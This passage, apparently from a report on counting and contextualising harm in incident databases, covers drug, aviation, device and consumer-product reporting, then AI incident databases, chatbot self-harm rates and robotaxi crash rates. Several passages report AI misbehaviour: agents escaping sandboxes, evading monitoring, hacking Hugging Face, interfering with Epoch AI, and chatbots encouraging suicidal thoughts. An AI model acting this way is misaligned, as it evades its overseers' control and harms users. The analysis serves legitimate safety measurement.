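Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, had the tablets retested and confirmed that they met international standards. Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* (2013) explains why some patients could still have been harmed. Two versions of a drug count as equivalent if they behave alike on average, but small differences in absorption can matter to an individual who takes thyroxine. A few patients probably did need a new dose, and a few may have reacted to an ingredient. These cases cannot easily account for a peak of 492 reports in a month. By mid-2009, about 80% of thyroxine patients were taking the new tablets even though they had alternatives.

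In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue that the surge was an improvement, because patients usually report too few side effects and the coverage partly corrected this. They may be right about the early reports, but a count from September 2008 still isn't comparable with one from 2006, and anyone running a database has to keep the two periods distinct. After a famous case of a chatbot encouraging a delusion, later reports may borrow words from the news stories, so editors should keep each reporter's original words and note when the coverage began.

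### NASA's survey of pilots

Officials who have seen publicity distort a count may decide to withhold the data. NASA withheld data from a survey designed to avoid the weaknesses of voluntary reports.

American pilots can voluntarily report safety problems to a system run by NASA. That system is unsuitable for measuring changes in safety, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General, so from 2001 to 2004 NASA's contractor surveyed a sample of pilots about events they had experienced. About 24,000 airline pilots took part and the project cost $11.3 million, but NASA published no results.

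The Associated Press requested the data under freedom-of-information law and was refused in 2007. AviationPros' *Airline profits not valued more than safety, NASA says* quotes the refusal, in which an official wrote that release "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other aviation companies. It also cites an anonymous source who said pilots had reported at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incursions as other government systems showed.

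Congress called a hearing within days. *Aviation Safety* (2007), the House Committee on Science and Technology's briefing for its members, points out that the public could already read pilots' vivid accounts of near misses in the voluntary system, and that people keep flying even after crashes. The committee had asked NASA for any record of the aviation industry objecting to release, and NASA found none, so NASA's fear of lost confidence was apparently a guess.

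NASA had a better reason to be cautious. Its head, Michael Griffin, told the committee that nobody had validated the method that turned pilots' answers into national totals, and that some totals, such as those for engine failures, looked doubtful (Griffin, 2007, *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*). He disowned the wording of the refusal and promised to release what the agency could without identifying pilots or exposing confidential commercial information. NASA released the first batch on 31 December 2007.

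The doubts were justified. *Aviation Safety* (2009), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the survey's design was appropriate but its sampling was problematic. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that pilots of large wide-body aircraft were over-represented and those of small aircraft under-represented. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported that the reviewers advised against using the results to measure safety rates or trends.

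So a newspaper that printed the doubled figures as fact might well have misled its readers. But secrecy also left readers with an anonymous leak and a refusal that seemed to protect airlines. If NASA had published the method and its known problems in 2005, outside statisticians could have found the sampling bias years earlier. Pilots' anonymity was a legitimate concern, but NASA could have protected it without withholding everything. *NASA Air Safety Update* (Cowing, 2009) quotes the auditors as observing that other agencies have ways to give sensitive data to suitable researchers.

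### Bird strikes

In January 2009 an airliner struck a flock of geese after leaving New York and landed in the Hudson River. The Associated Press asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its database of bird strikes, which held more than 100,000 reports. The FAA had published parts of it but withheld details about airports and airlines, so the public could not learn which airports had a severe bird problem (Claims Journal, 2009).

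On 19 March the FAA proposed to make this secrecy formal. It feared that airports and airlines would stop reporting voluntarily, and that the public would get an "inaccurate perception" of safety by comparing raw numbers. An airport that reports diligently can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. The FAA estimated that only 20% of strikes were reported, according to Scientific American's *Damaging*.

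The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, drew the opposite conclusion from the risk of bad comparisons. Nolan Law Group's *Proposal To Keep Data On Bird Strikes Secret Rebuffed* (2020) quotes the board's objection that keeping the data secret would make "valid comparisons among airports" impossible. Researchers need to know where a strike happened before they can adjust for traffic or reporting habits. Similarly, parents who wanted to judge vaccine lots could not adjust for lot size when the government published the counts without the lot sizes.

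LaHood, who was also transportation secretary during the Toyota affair, dropped the plan in April. He told The Washington Post that the public comments ran "99.9 percent" in favour of access, according to *FAA drops plan to make bird-strike data secret* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The FAA opened the whole database on 24 April, removing only a little private information, such as personal phone numbers.

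Some of the misreading the FAA had feared did happen. News stories reported that bird strikes were rising, although, as AVweb's *FAA Backs Off Proposal To Keep Bird-Strike Data Secret* points out, nobody could tell whether there were more strikes or more reports. But the number of reports did not fall, as the FAA had feared it would. By 2019 the FAA was recording more than 17,000 strikes a year, nearly twice as many as in 2009. More traffic, more birds and greater willingness to report could all have contributed, so the rise does not prove that openness encourages reporting, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that openness would stop people from reporting.

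### Hidden reports on medical devices

Secrecy that looks administrative can conceal safety problems, as it did with surgical staplers. Surgeons use staplers to cut and seal tissue inside the body, and a misfire can cause serious bleeding or a leak. The FDA runs a public database of device injuries and malfunctions, which doctors and researchers search to see whether a problem is common. But for about 100 types of device, including staplers, the FDA let manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it kept those summaries out of the public database.

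In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed how many device reports manufacturers had sent to the FDA outside its public database. For 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the non-public route. Across all devices, the hidden summaries covered at least 1.1 million events since 2016. The FDA ended the non-public reporting programme and in June 2019 published two decades of summaries, covering more than five million events.

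The exemption had a sensible rationale, since a reviewer learns little from the thousandth description of a familiar malfunction. But a surgeon who searched the public database saw 84 reports and had no sign that any were missing. The hidden reports made the public count useless as a guide to how often staplers malfunctioned. This does not mean that staplers were over a hundred times as dangerous as people had thought, because most malfunctions injure nobody and the risk also depends on how many operations were performed.

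Editors of AI databases will face the same temptation with common harms such as sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud. They can reasonably group such cases, as long as the public total includes them and readers can see roughly how many there are.

### SaferProducts.gov and the single disputed report

The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to make complaints public while giving companies a chance to object. A 2008 law required it to build a public complaint site, and SaferProducts.gov opened in March 2011. Consumers, doctors, government agencies and some others can report an injury, or a risk of one, from a household product. They must give their contact details and affirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge, but the site does not publish their names.

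The commission aims to send an eligible report to the manufacturer within five business days and normally publishes it ten business days after that. The company can post a comment beside the report, ask the commission to remove confidential information, or argue that the report is materially inaccurate. An August 2011 amendment gave the commission up to five more business days to consider a claim of material inaccuracy. If the commission has not decided by the deadline, it publishes the report anyway. The commission warns in a disclaimer that it "does not guarantee the accuracy, completeness, or adequacy" of the contents.

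Companies had warned that the site would fill with false accusations, and one of them soon challenged a report in which a local government agency attributed an infant's death to its product. The company disputed the link and, when the commission decided to publish a revised version of the report, sued under the name "Company Doe". In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the report was materially inaccurate and barred the commission from publishing it. The judge also let the company keep its name secret and sealed much of the case.

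The company's complaint was reasonable, because readers are likely to remember that a product was named in a report of an infant's death and forget the disclaimer. A correction months later may not undo the damage. A waiting period at least gives editors a chance to catch a wrong model number or an unsupported claim of cause before anyone copies the entry.

The sealing was much harder to defend, because it prevented outsiders from judging whether the commission or the company was right. Consumer groups appealed against it, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the secrecy had violated the public's right of access and that the company should not have been allowed to sue under a false name. The report stayed out of the database because the commission had dropped its own appeal, but the public could now read the arguments in the case.

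## Deciding what counts as one entry

SaferProducts.gov publishes one entry for each complaint it accepts. An AI incident database that works from news coverage cannot create one entry per article, because dozens of articles may describe the same crash, and a single article may describe many separate frauds. Somebody has to decide what counts as one incident, and every total depends on that decision.

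In May 2026 McGregor, who runs the nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database, gave a talk with a slide titled "Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports". At the end of April the newest incident was number 1470, according to Atherton, so there were about four reports for each incident. The title was accurate, but a listener could easily have mistaken reports for incidents. Reports are also hard to count. The copy of the database that Mengesha and colleagues searched held more reports (6,787) on fewer incidents (1,405), probably because the two report totals include different things.

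### The editor's five questions

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask, before creating an incident, whether there was a specific event, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether it caused harm or a credible near miss, whether the system helped cause that outcome, and whether the evidence is adequate. Incident 1543, in which a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, meets these criteria fairly easily because it has a date, a place and a named system, and obstructing an ambulance is more than an inconvenience. If a regulator later investigates, its notice becomes another report on the same incident.

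An entry must describe a specific event, which rules out forecasts, general criticism of a product and most claims about trends. Editors do not need to know which model was involved, but they need a source that establishes that an AI system was involved.

Under the guide's but-for test for causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company collects employee data to train an AI model and then leaks it through ordinary access controls, the case fails the test because AI had no part in the leak. Fraud is harder to judge. In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a Florida couple's missing puppy to ask them for a vet's fee. The database includes the case, although a scammer with enough time could have edited a photograph by hand. Editors have a good deal of discretion in interpreting "in much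 the same way".

The threshold for harm is low. An invented legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but not if someone catches it in a private draft. A chatbot outage would count if it interrupted emergency care, but complaints alone are not enough, even from thousands of people.

Whether a near miss counts as an entry depends on what stopped the harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, there is usually no entry because its safeguard worked, but there is one if a worker has to cut the power. This rule is ambiguous because the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows. In Incident 1374, a sepsis alert, reportedly AI-generated, prompted treatment that might have harmed a dialysis patient, and a clinician intervened. The editors accepted it as an incident, but a hospital could argue that the clinician was part of the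 system, which had therefore worked. A database should decide in advance whether to count such cases. Counting them and recording who caught the error seems better than leaving out every mistake that a human reviewer stops.

An entry needs only one source that supports its essential facts. Editors must revisit an entry when later reporting undermines it. If the claim that AI was involved can no longer be supported, editors may reclassify or remove the entry, so a total can fall even if nothing has become safer.

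### Repeated events and campaigns

Some systems fail in the same way many times. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) predicted that processing each repetition from scratch would overwhelm human editors. It proposed grouping repetitions as "variants" of the first known incident, each with an identifier made of the database's name, the incident number and a variant number.

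A variant has to involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. In March 2026, two delivery robots reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. The robots came from different companies, Serve Robotics and Coco, so the crashes are separate incidents rather than variants. When the system is unknown, as in most scams, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the records as related incidents. They also let editors create a new incident instead of a variant if grouping would hide a distinct place, actor or institutional response.

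A coordinated campaign can count as a single incident if the same people used the same tools for the same purpose. This rule is reasonable but produces odd totals. The puppy scam has one entry, and a similar scam on another Florida family with a missing dog has its own. The Taiwanese romance scam, with thousands of alleged victims, also has only one. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database covers three separate events in which AI agents run by a safety-testing firm interfered with the research organisation Epoch AI.

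The guide also allows a campaign and one of its parts to have separate entries if the part has its own date, victim or consequences. This helps readers find both, but anyone who adds up all the incident numbers will count that part twice.

Coverage of an incident occasionally causes another incident. Ars Technica covered the AI agent that had shamed a matplotlib maintainer, then retracted the article because it presented apparently AI-generated text as the maintainer's own words. The article had caused a separate harm, so the database's editors gave it its own incident number.

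### Automated collection

The OECD's monitor makes these decisions with software. According to the OECD, language models first classify each news event, then classify its individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among those articles. If two of three articles are classified as hazards, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. A different selection of articles could therefore change the label of the same event. To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and another model checks whether any of them match.

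The monitor's advantage is volume. Its total rose from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,027 in mid-November, or roughly 23 entries a day, while the human editors of the AI Incident Database added about two a day between August and mid-November. But the software also includes entries that an editor would probably reject. One from September, headed "China's Spy Chief Warns of AI-Driven National Security Threats", appears to describe a speech rather than an incident.

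More strangely, the OECD monitor took the Loss of Control Observatory's July total from an August news story and filed it as an incident in its own right. The monitor's software has a category for complementary information, which would have suited the story well. According to the machine-written explanation, that category doesn't apply because the article is mainly about "the incidents themselves". The explanation also lists harms including "injury to persons via cyberattacks".

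The mistake is understandable because the story describes harms, but a monthly total has no single date, victim or system. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual cases should be filed as a hazard. Filing it as an incident adds one event that did not happen and represents more than 300 alleged events as one. If the monitor had already filed some of those events from earlier coverage, it has also counted them twice.

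To its credit, the OECD publishes the software's reasoning and marks it as AI-generated. Without that, outsiders would have struggled to see why the entry was there.

### Seventy-seven entries and three cases

Mengesha and colleagues' search for self-harm cases involving chatbots shows how much the unit of counting matters. In the OECD monitor, they filtered for American incidents that involved chatbots or generated content and led to death, physical injury or psychological harm. They then had a language model look for matches and checked the results themselves. In the AI Incident Database, they also had a model estimate how many instances of harm each matching entry described.

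| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in those entries | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

Most of the 77 OECD entries concerned actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or the general tendency of chatbots to respond badly. The researchers call this last group composite narratives. Removing these and the duplicates left three cases, one of them a murder-suicide, with four instances of harm in total. The monitor's four-day limit makes duplicates hard to avoid, since a death may make the news in one month, a lawsuit in another and a settlement a year later.

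The AI Incident Database had less than a sixth as many matching entries but twice as many individual cases. The two searches used different filters, so this is not a clean test of coverage. Still, a database with more entries has not necessarily found more events.

Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people, three were safety tests in which researchers had drawn harmful responses from a chatbot, and three were composites. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the harm count: OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harms such as suicide. A headline writer could use the same 12 entries to justify either "six cases" or "up to 110,025".

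Mengesha and colleagues treat databases as giving a hard lower limit on harm, reasoning that the true amount cannot be less than what is already on record. That holds for the six individual cases if the accounts are true, but not for the figure of 10,014, which rests on a model's reading of two general documents. Their written procedure also requires analysts to abstain from naming a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had only two.

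People disagree about these matches too. The researchers had three people judge whether incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars, and four people did so for one about chatbots. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the human raters averaged 0.56 with one another on cars and 0.68 on chatbots, which suggests that two careful editors would often produce different totals. The language model's average agreement with the humans was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81, but there were too few raters to show that the model is as good as a person.

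### Harms without clear edges

Better editing would remove many duplicates, but some harms do not divide neatly into separate incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes four recurring difficulties.

One difficulty is deciding when an incident starts and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued after the accusations stopped because many children had gone into foster care. The database has a single entry for the whole scandal. Giving each family its own entry would be just as defensible, but would produce a vastly larger count.

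Databases can give different dates for even a short event. The AI Incident Database dates the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to 11 July 2026, when it began. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives the same start date in its summary but dates the entry itself 25 July. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event, then the date harm first occurred, and a publication date only as a last resort.

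Repeated events are also hard to divide into entries, especially when the sources do not separate them. An investigation may group a dozen car crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart, so an editor could not write an entry for each one.

Some harm appears only in aggregate. Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election result. Perhaps no individual viewer was identifiably harmed, but the effect on public life could be serious. Paeth and colleagues report that the database chooses to index such cases. Under the stricter October 2026 guide, editors treat a purely statistical disparity as a hazard until someone identifies the underlying events. They do not have to revise every old entry to match, so entries from different years may follow different rules.

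Editors may lack facts about an incident because a company holds logs they cannot see, or because the logs no longer exist. Mandatory reporting would help only in the first case.

### Broad and narrow rules

A broad rule admits hazards, warnings and aggregate claims, so the database can catch problems early and include harms that no individual victim can prove. But readers may assume that every entry describes something that happened. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its website shows one combined total by default, so a journalist who called all 14,530 "AI incidents" would have been wrong about more than a third of them, even if the software had labelled every entry correctly.

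A narrow rule admits only bounded events with an identifiable harm. This makes the database's totals more meaningful, but readers may assume that no harm occurred where there are no entries. By 2022 the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors held them back pending evidence that the system had misidentified someone. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead argue that the system's existence already violated Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. If so, harm had already occurred, and the editors did not need evidence of a misidentification.

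The team proposed a separate tier for hazards because of the backlog of such cases. This seems the best compromise, since the database can collect hazards without counting them as incidents. It works only if the tiers stay separate wherever a total appears, including in search results and downloads.

### Fields and counting rules to publish

Each entry should carry enough information for an outsider to recount the database under a different rule.

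| Field | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Type | Incident, near miss, hazard or aggregate claim, and the date of any change |
| Dates | When the event happened, when the first report appeared and when the editor created the entry, with the basis for the event date |
| Sources | The number of reports, and how many of them are independent |
| Events covered | How many separate harmful events the entry includes, as a range, and who made the estimate |
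| AI involvement | Known or only suspected, with the passage that supports it |
| Links | Variants, related incidents, any larger campaign and any retired duplicate numbers |
| Boundary note | Why the editor combined or separated events, where this is not obvious |

Paeth and colleagues describe a precedent for the known-or-suspected label, in a classification scheme that also stores the relevant text and the annotator's reasons.

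The counting rules can be short:

- The headline total counts incidents. Near misses, hazards and aggregate claims each get their own total.
- A campaign and its parts never both count towards the same total.
- An estimate taken from an aggregate claim stays out of the sum of individual cases.
- Every total carries the date of the data and the version of the inclusion rules.
- When editors merge, reclassify or remove an entry, a public log says so.
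- Two editors independently classify a sample of entries each year, and the database publishes how often they agree.

Under these rules, the 2025 search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm would return six incidents, three hazards (the safety tests) and three aggregate claims. OpenAI's figure for its users would appear beside its own entry and would not be added to any total.

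## Finding a denominator and showing it

Careful editors can establish the numerator, such as the six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database for 2025. Someone still has to find the denominator, which is exposure. For AI, this usually means piecing it together from numbers that companies and pollsters published for other reasons.

### Fitting the exposure to the question

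Mengesha and colleagues write every question in the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count and T is the timeframe. S and O together define the denominator. In their chatbot question, S is conversations between American users and chatbots, O is the user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, R is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and T is a calendar year. This denominator excludes conversations about unrelated topics such as recipes, which would make the rate look much smaller without making anyone safer.

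The choice of unit also matters. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do, presumably because people in a crisis also send many ordinary messages. The share of users is better for estimating how many people may need help, and the share of messages is better for estimating how often ChatGPT has to answer a difficult message. Similarly, a city deciding whether to license robotaxis needs injuries per mile, while a hospital planning its emergency department needs the total number of injuries.

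A question can also be too narrow. If an analyst asks only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a search will find few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or nonfatal attempts. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a reason to revise the question.

They sort the evidence for harm and exposure into four tiers:

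| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that American law requires |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Chatbot conversations, from user numbers and market shares |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match |
| 4 | Decline to estimate | AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms |

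Analysts drop to the fourth tier when the experts cannot agree or when their range spans more than a factor of 100. The final rate gets the lower of the confidence levels for its numerator and denominator, so an excellent count of crashes divided by a rough guess at mileage is treated as a rough guess.

### The chatbot calculation

The estimates of relevant and harmful conversations come from the second tier. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They divided these figures by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%, and multiplied by 18%, the American share of ChatGPT users. This gave about 34 million American weekly users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They filled in the missing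 months by linear interpolation.

Next, the team needed the share of users who discuss suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to every month and every chatbot.

Finally they assumed a share of bad responses, which they took from OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. For any week:

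**harmful conversations = weekly users × 0.15% × share of bad responses**

The table applies this to three months. The July figure for users is a straight-line estimate.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American weekly users | 34 million | 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week | 51,000 | 248,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share of bad responses | 60% | 60% | 8% |
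| Harmful conversations a week | 31,000 | 149,000 | 29,000 |

Adding up the months gives 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. The rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the new rate is 1.7/3, or about 0.56, of the old one. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.)

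The number of harmful conversations rose while the rate fell because the total number of conversations grew faster than the rate shrank. With three times as many conversations, the rate would have had to fall below 20% for the number of harmful ones to fall. Reporting only the rate makes 2025 sound like a good year, although an estimated 1.6 million more conversations went badly than in 2024.

The yearly totals also don't show the changes within 2025. Harmful conversations peaked in July and had fallen by about 80% by December, to slightly below the level of January 2024, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change. A database that reported "up 1.7-fold" in January 2026 would have implied that the problem was growing, although the same data showed a large fall since July.

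### Testing the assumptions

The fall in the rate comes mostly from an assumption. The team used 60% for every month of 2024, so the calculated rate for that year had to be 60%. The exposure figures affect the 2025 rate only through the weight they give each month.

The shares of bad responses are therefore the most important inputs, and they are uncertain. OpenAI picked its test conversations because they were likely to draw bad answers, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The true shares in ordinary use are probably lower, which would make both 2.4 million and 4 million too high. If the tests overstate every model's failures by the same factor, the ratio of 0.56 still holds. OpenAI also counts as bad any reply that does not fully comply with its guidelines, and some of those replies may neither encourage suicide nor fail to discourage it.

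The early 60% is the weakest number. It describes GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model for much of that period, and stands in for earlier models because OpenAI published nothing about them. When clinicians compared answers to 630 hard conversations about self-harm, they found 52% fewer bad ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%. If the new model's share was 8% and the clinicians' comparison held generally, GPT-4o's share would have been about 17%, and the overall rate would have fallen only from 17% in 2024 to about 14% in 2025. The result therefore depends heavily on the 60%, though the 17% isn't a better estimate, because the clinicians graded a different set of conversations and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

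The improvement late in 2025 has better support. OpenAI estimates that bad responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after it updated its safeguards and model, close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%.

The 0.15% is a single snapshot of ChatGPT users worldwide. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the result. As an invented example, suppose that 50 in every 100,000 users really discuss suicidal plans, and that the detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 150 people, or 0.15%, which is three times the true figure. If the error stayed the same, it would inflate both years' totals equally and would not make the rate appear to change between them.

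The estimate of 243 million American users also looks too high. Mengesha and colleagues themselves put the number of American adults who use the internet at about 249 million, so nearly all of them would have to use a chatbot every week. The calculation probably counts people once for each chatbot they use. The estimate could still be roughly right as a measure of conversations, but not as a count of people.

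The assumption most open to doubt is that ChatGPT's figures apply to every other chatbot, since ChatGPT's market share was shrinking and Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, ChatGPT's nearest rival, by May 2026. However, the fall in the overall rate does not depend much on this assumption. If every rival had stayed at 60% throughout 2025, there would have been about 5.4 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and the overall rate would still have fallen, to about 43%. Even if every relevant conversation with a rival in 2025 had been harmful, the rate would have been about 57%. For the rate to have risen, the rivals would need to have been much safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and much worse in 2025.

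The totals are less reliable. Companion apps, on which users talk to invented characters, may attract more people in distress than ChatGPT, and their makers design the characters to agree with users. These apps are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers. A national average could improve while things got worse for them, so teenagers on companion apps need their own question and denominator.

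Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", their label for rising exposure with a falling rate. "Escalating" means a rising rate with rising or steady exposure. They assume each harm total probably lies between half and double the estimate, and each exposure total within a factor of 1.5. They then draw thousands of random combinations of these totals and classify each one. The final weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

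Under the team's formulas, the rate falls clearly in roughly 82% of the draws. An adjustment then moves some of that weight to "unclassifiable" because other draws point the opposite way, so the resulting 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer. The uncertainty factors are rough judgements, and the method draws harm and exposure independently even though the team calculated one from the other. A public page should probably just say that the rate seems to have fallen, with medium confidence at best, and give the exact figure only in the technical notes.

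### Miles driven, and compared with whom

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems, which help a human who is still responsible for the car. In 2022 it released counts of driver-assistance crashes without the miles people had driven with those systems on, although distance should make exposure easier to measure for cars than for vaccines. As with the vaccine lots of unknown size, readers could rank manufacturers by number of reports but could not calculate their crash rates. A manufacturer whose cars report crashes automatically could also top the ranking because it would learn of crashes that its competitors missed.

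Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported self-driving car crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork. The team took the totals announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up using an estimate of Waymo's share of the industry. This estimate was the average of two figures, 49% from mileage and 68% from crash reports. Using a share of crashes to estimate a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which readers might want to use the data to check. The 2025 crash rate is below the 2024 rate with either figure, at about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone.

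The 5.4 is not comparable to most human crash rates, because operators of self-driving cars must report even very minor contact, whereas most human crash statistics come from police reports. In 41% of the reported Waymo collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the accounts of reported crashes for *Rise of the machines* (2026) and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police about only 22% of them. Human drivers in the areas they studied had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Comparing that with 5.4 would make self-driving cars look more dangerous, but the comparable figure for Waymo was 1.28.

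Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. To get the human figure, Waymo took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

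That correction is reasonable, but it shows that an "82% reduction" depends on the human benchmark as well as on the robotaxis. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark rises from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction looks much larger in San Francisco mainly because the human figure is higher there.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives their results for three cities. The Austin result comes from a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), which adds that the institute attributed that result to a small sample.

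| City | Waymo's comparison (injury crashes) | Insurance institute's comparison (police-reportable crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | slightly more |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

San Francisco has the largest reduction of these four cities in one column but only a modest one in the other. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, and the institute's covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, so both could be right. But if a database printed "90% safer in San Francisco" without the outcome, the dates and the benchmark, readers couldn't tell what the figure meant.

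Leaving out freeways on both sides makes the comparison fairer for city streets, but it also means the result doesn't apply to freeway driving. 凤凰网 reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's data occurred on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes injure fewer people. It also reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so these miles lower the injury rate however well the car drives. Empty cars probably don't explain most of the gap, because Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car.

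Both analyses find an advantage, and overall it is too large for any one of these objections to remove easily. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and cost of losses before its members price automated miles differently. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow, and that regulators therefore need to collect better mileage and crash data.

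### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escapes from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), attempts to avoid monitoring and the hijacking of websites. Some incidents happened in internal tests and others in the real world, and some attempts failed. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

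Mills also supplied part of a denominator by pointing out that AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. The rate for 30,000 incidents would be 10% if they came from 300,000 runs and 1% if they came from 3 million. Nobody outside the companies can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and test runs are the wrong denominator for incidents that happened in ordinary use.

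The one real rate in the article is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain adversarial test runs, in which it could not complete the task without escaping. In the question form, S is test runs of Opus 5.5 and O is facing a task that requires an escape. The rate applies only to those runs. Multiplying it by a company's total number of runs would be a mistake, because most of them may not have involved such a task. The rate still matters even though the tests were artificial, because real users might accidentally give the model a task it can complete only by escaping.

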